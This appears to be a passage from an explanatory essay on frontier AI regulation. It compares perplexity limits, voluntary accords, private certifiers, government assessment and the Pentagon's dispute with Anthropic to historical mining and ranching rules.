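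OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who first proposed the measure, had already conceded some of this. According to Larsen and colleagues, he acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, is not directly tied to particular dangers and misses progress outside pretraining. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, either.

Frontier groups also had trouble with rules that measured the wrong thing. The Fort Dodge club wanted its members to improve their claims, but by one account a notice and four logs were enough. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company would find it harder to fake all of these at once, though even an honest company would find the last one difficult to measure.

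On September 29, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, and Amodei writes that it encourages the whole industry to admit outside evaluators. VandeHei and Allen note that Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects more interest once Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but the White House may resist.

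### Would the rules favor the companies that proposed them?

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules in its favor. He argues that large companies can afford the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while smaller businesses that customize their own models cannot.

The arithmetic supports him. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04 percent of sales for a company that sells $50 billion, but 20 percent for one that sells $100 million. Wyoming's history supports him too, since ranchers there used the Maverick Law to give their own association control of the roundup and of unbranded calves.

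But insiders also wrote the mining codes, and many of those rules limited the people who already held claims. Who bears the burden of a rule and who can change it matter more than who proposes it. The Maverick Law took cattle from outsiders and put little burden on the ranchers who wrote it. A waiting period between models would burden the leading companies most, because they have the strongest models to use. By this test, Sacks's charge is fairly strong against expensive paperwork and weak against speed limits.

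A law can also exempt small companies, as SB 53 does with its $500 million threshold. This solves most of the problem for now, but may not for long. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that when a law defines advanced models by a fixed threshold, ordinary progress soon brings smaller companies under it. Exemptions also carry a risk, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

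*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks thinks the companies are free to slow down by themselves. He thinks they should be disciplined by product liability, where people harmed by a faulty product sue its maker, instead of a system of government approvals. Europe's strict new product liability rules start on December 9, 2026.

Lawsuits for damages did little for the farmers below California's hydraulic mines, who could not prove whose gravel had buried their land. Someone harmed by an AI model may find it easier to identify the company responsible. But a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit does the least to prevent the largest disasters.

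### Private rules under public oversight

Other writers want private bodies to make the rules under government supervision. In Ball's plan, the government would authorize several private organizations to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary. If a developer joined and met a higher standard of care, nobody could sue it under ordinary injury law for what its users did with its models.

Ball argues that government agencies would adapt too slowly. Some rules written before companies relied heavily on reinforcement learning set thresholds that missed models trained this way, even though these were among the most advanced. A limit based on perplexity would miss them too. He would therefore regulate companies instead of particular models, which would also cover models used only internally. Competing certifiers could try different approaches and pass safety information between developers,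 who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

Certifiers could also compete for customers by being lenient. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, but they depend on a government able and willing to discipline certifiers. The plan's protection from lawsuits is a more serious problem. The farmers on the Yuba stopped the dumping because one of them could take the mining companies to court. Under Ball's plan, a person harmed by someone's misuse of a certified company's model would lose the right to sue that company, even though he had no part in choosing the certifier or its rules.

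Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, make a broader case for voluntary standards. They argue that standards are the best realistic option, though not necessarily ideal, because experts can write them quickly and companies can use them in many countries. They cite the Internet Engineering Task Force, which wrote many of the internet's basic rules. It has no formal membership, and anyone can join its discussions, much as any miner could attend a camp meeting.

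Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that standards are not binding, that industry may capture the process and that the public has little say, but they believe careful design and government support can make these problems manageable. However, the internet is a favorable example because a device that ignores its standards may be unable to connect, so its maker loses customers at once. An AI model that skips a safety test works just as well for most users and may reach them sooner.

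Government assessors may be more practical than Ball suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposal to require the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. The paper argues that because there are only about five leading developers, government assessment could be faster than building a new private industry of assessors.

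But it also finds that the center could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the center missed a deadline. The rule's effectiveness would depend on the center's staff. Enforcement by officials sometimes failed on the frontier too, where some federal agents in the lead-mining districts helped smelters avoid royalties.

### When the government punished a company's limits

The federal government has been more willing to give AI companies orders for national security than for safety. According to CSIS, a June 2026 executive order let companies decide whether to give officials early access to their models. The same month, the government blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

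The government had a sharper dispute with Anthropic over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, published by The Next Web in October 2026, reports that a federal appeals court voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the designation.

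*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government argued Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and the majority agreed. A month earlier, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

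Ranchers had also lost to the federal government when they tried to enforce their own limits, but they were keeping other people off public land, while Anthropic was setting conditions on the use of its own product. The government's argument could apply well beyond weapons and surveillance, because a company needs some control over a model to keep many of its safety promises. In its 2025 policy, for instance, Anthropic had promised to withdraw a model from use if it could not make the model safe enough. A military customer could see that power as the same risk the court described.
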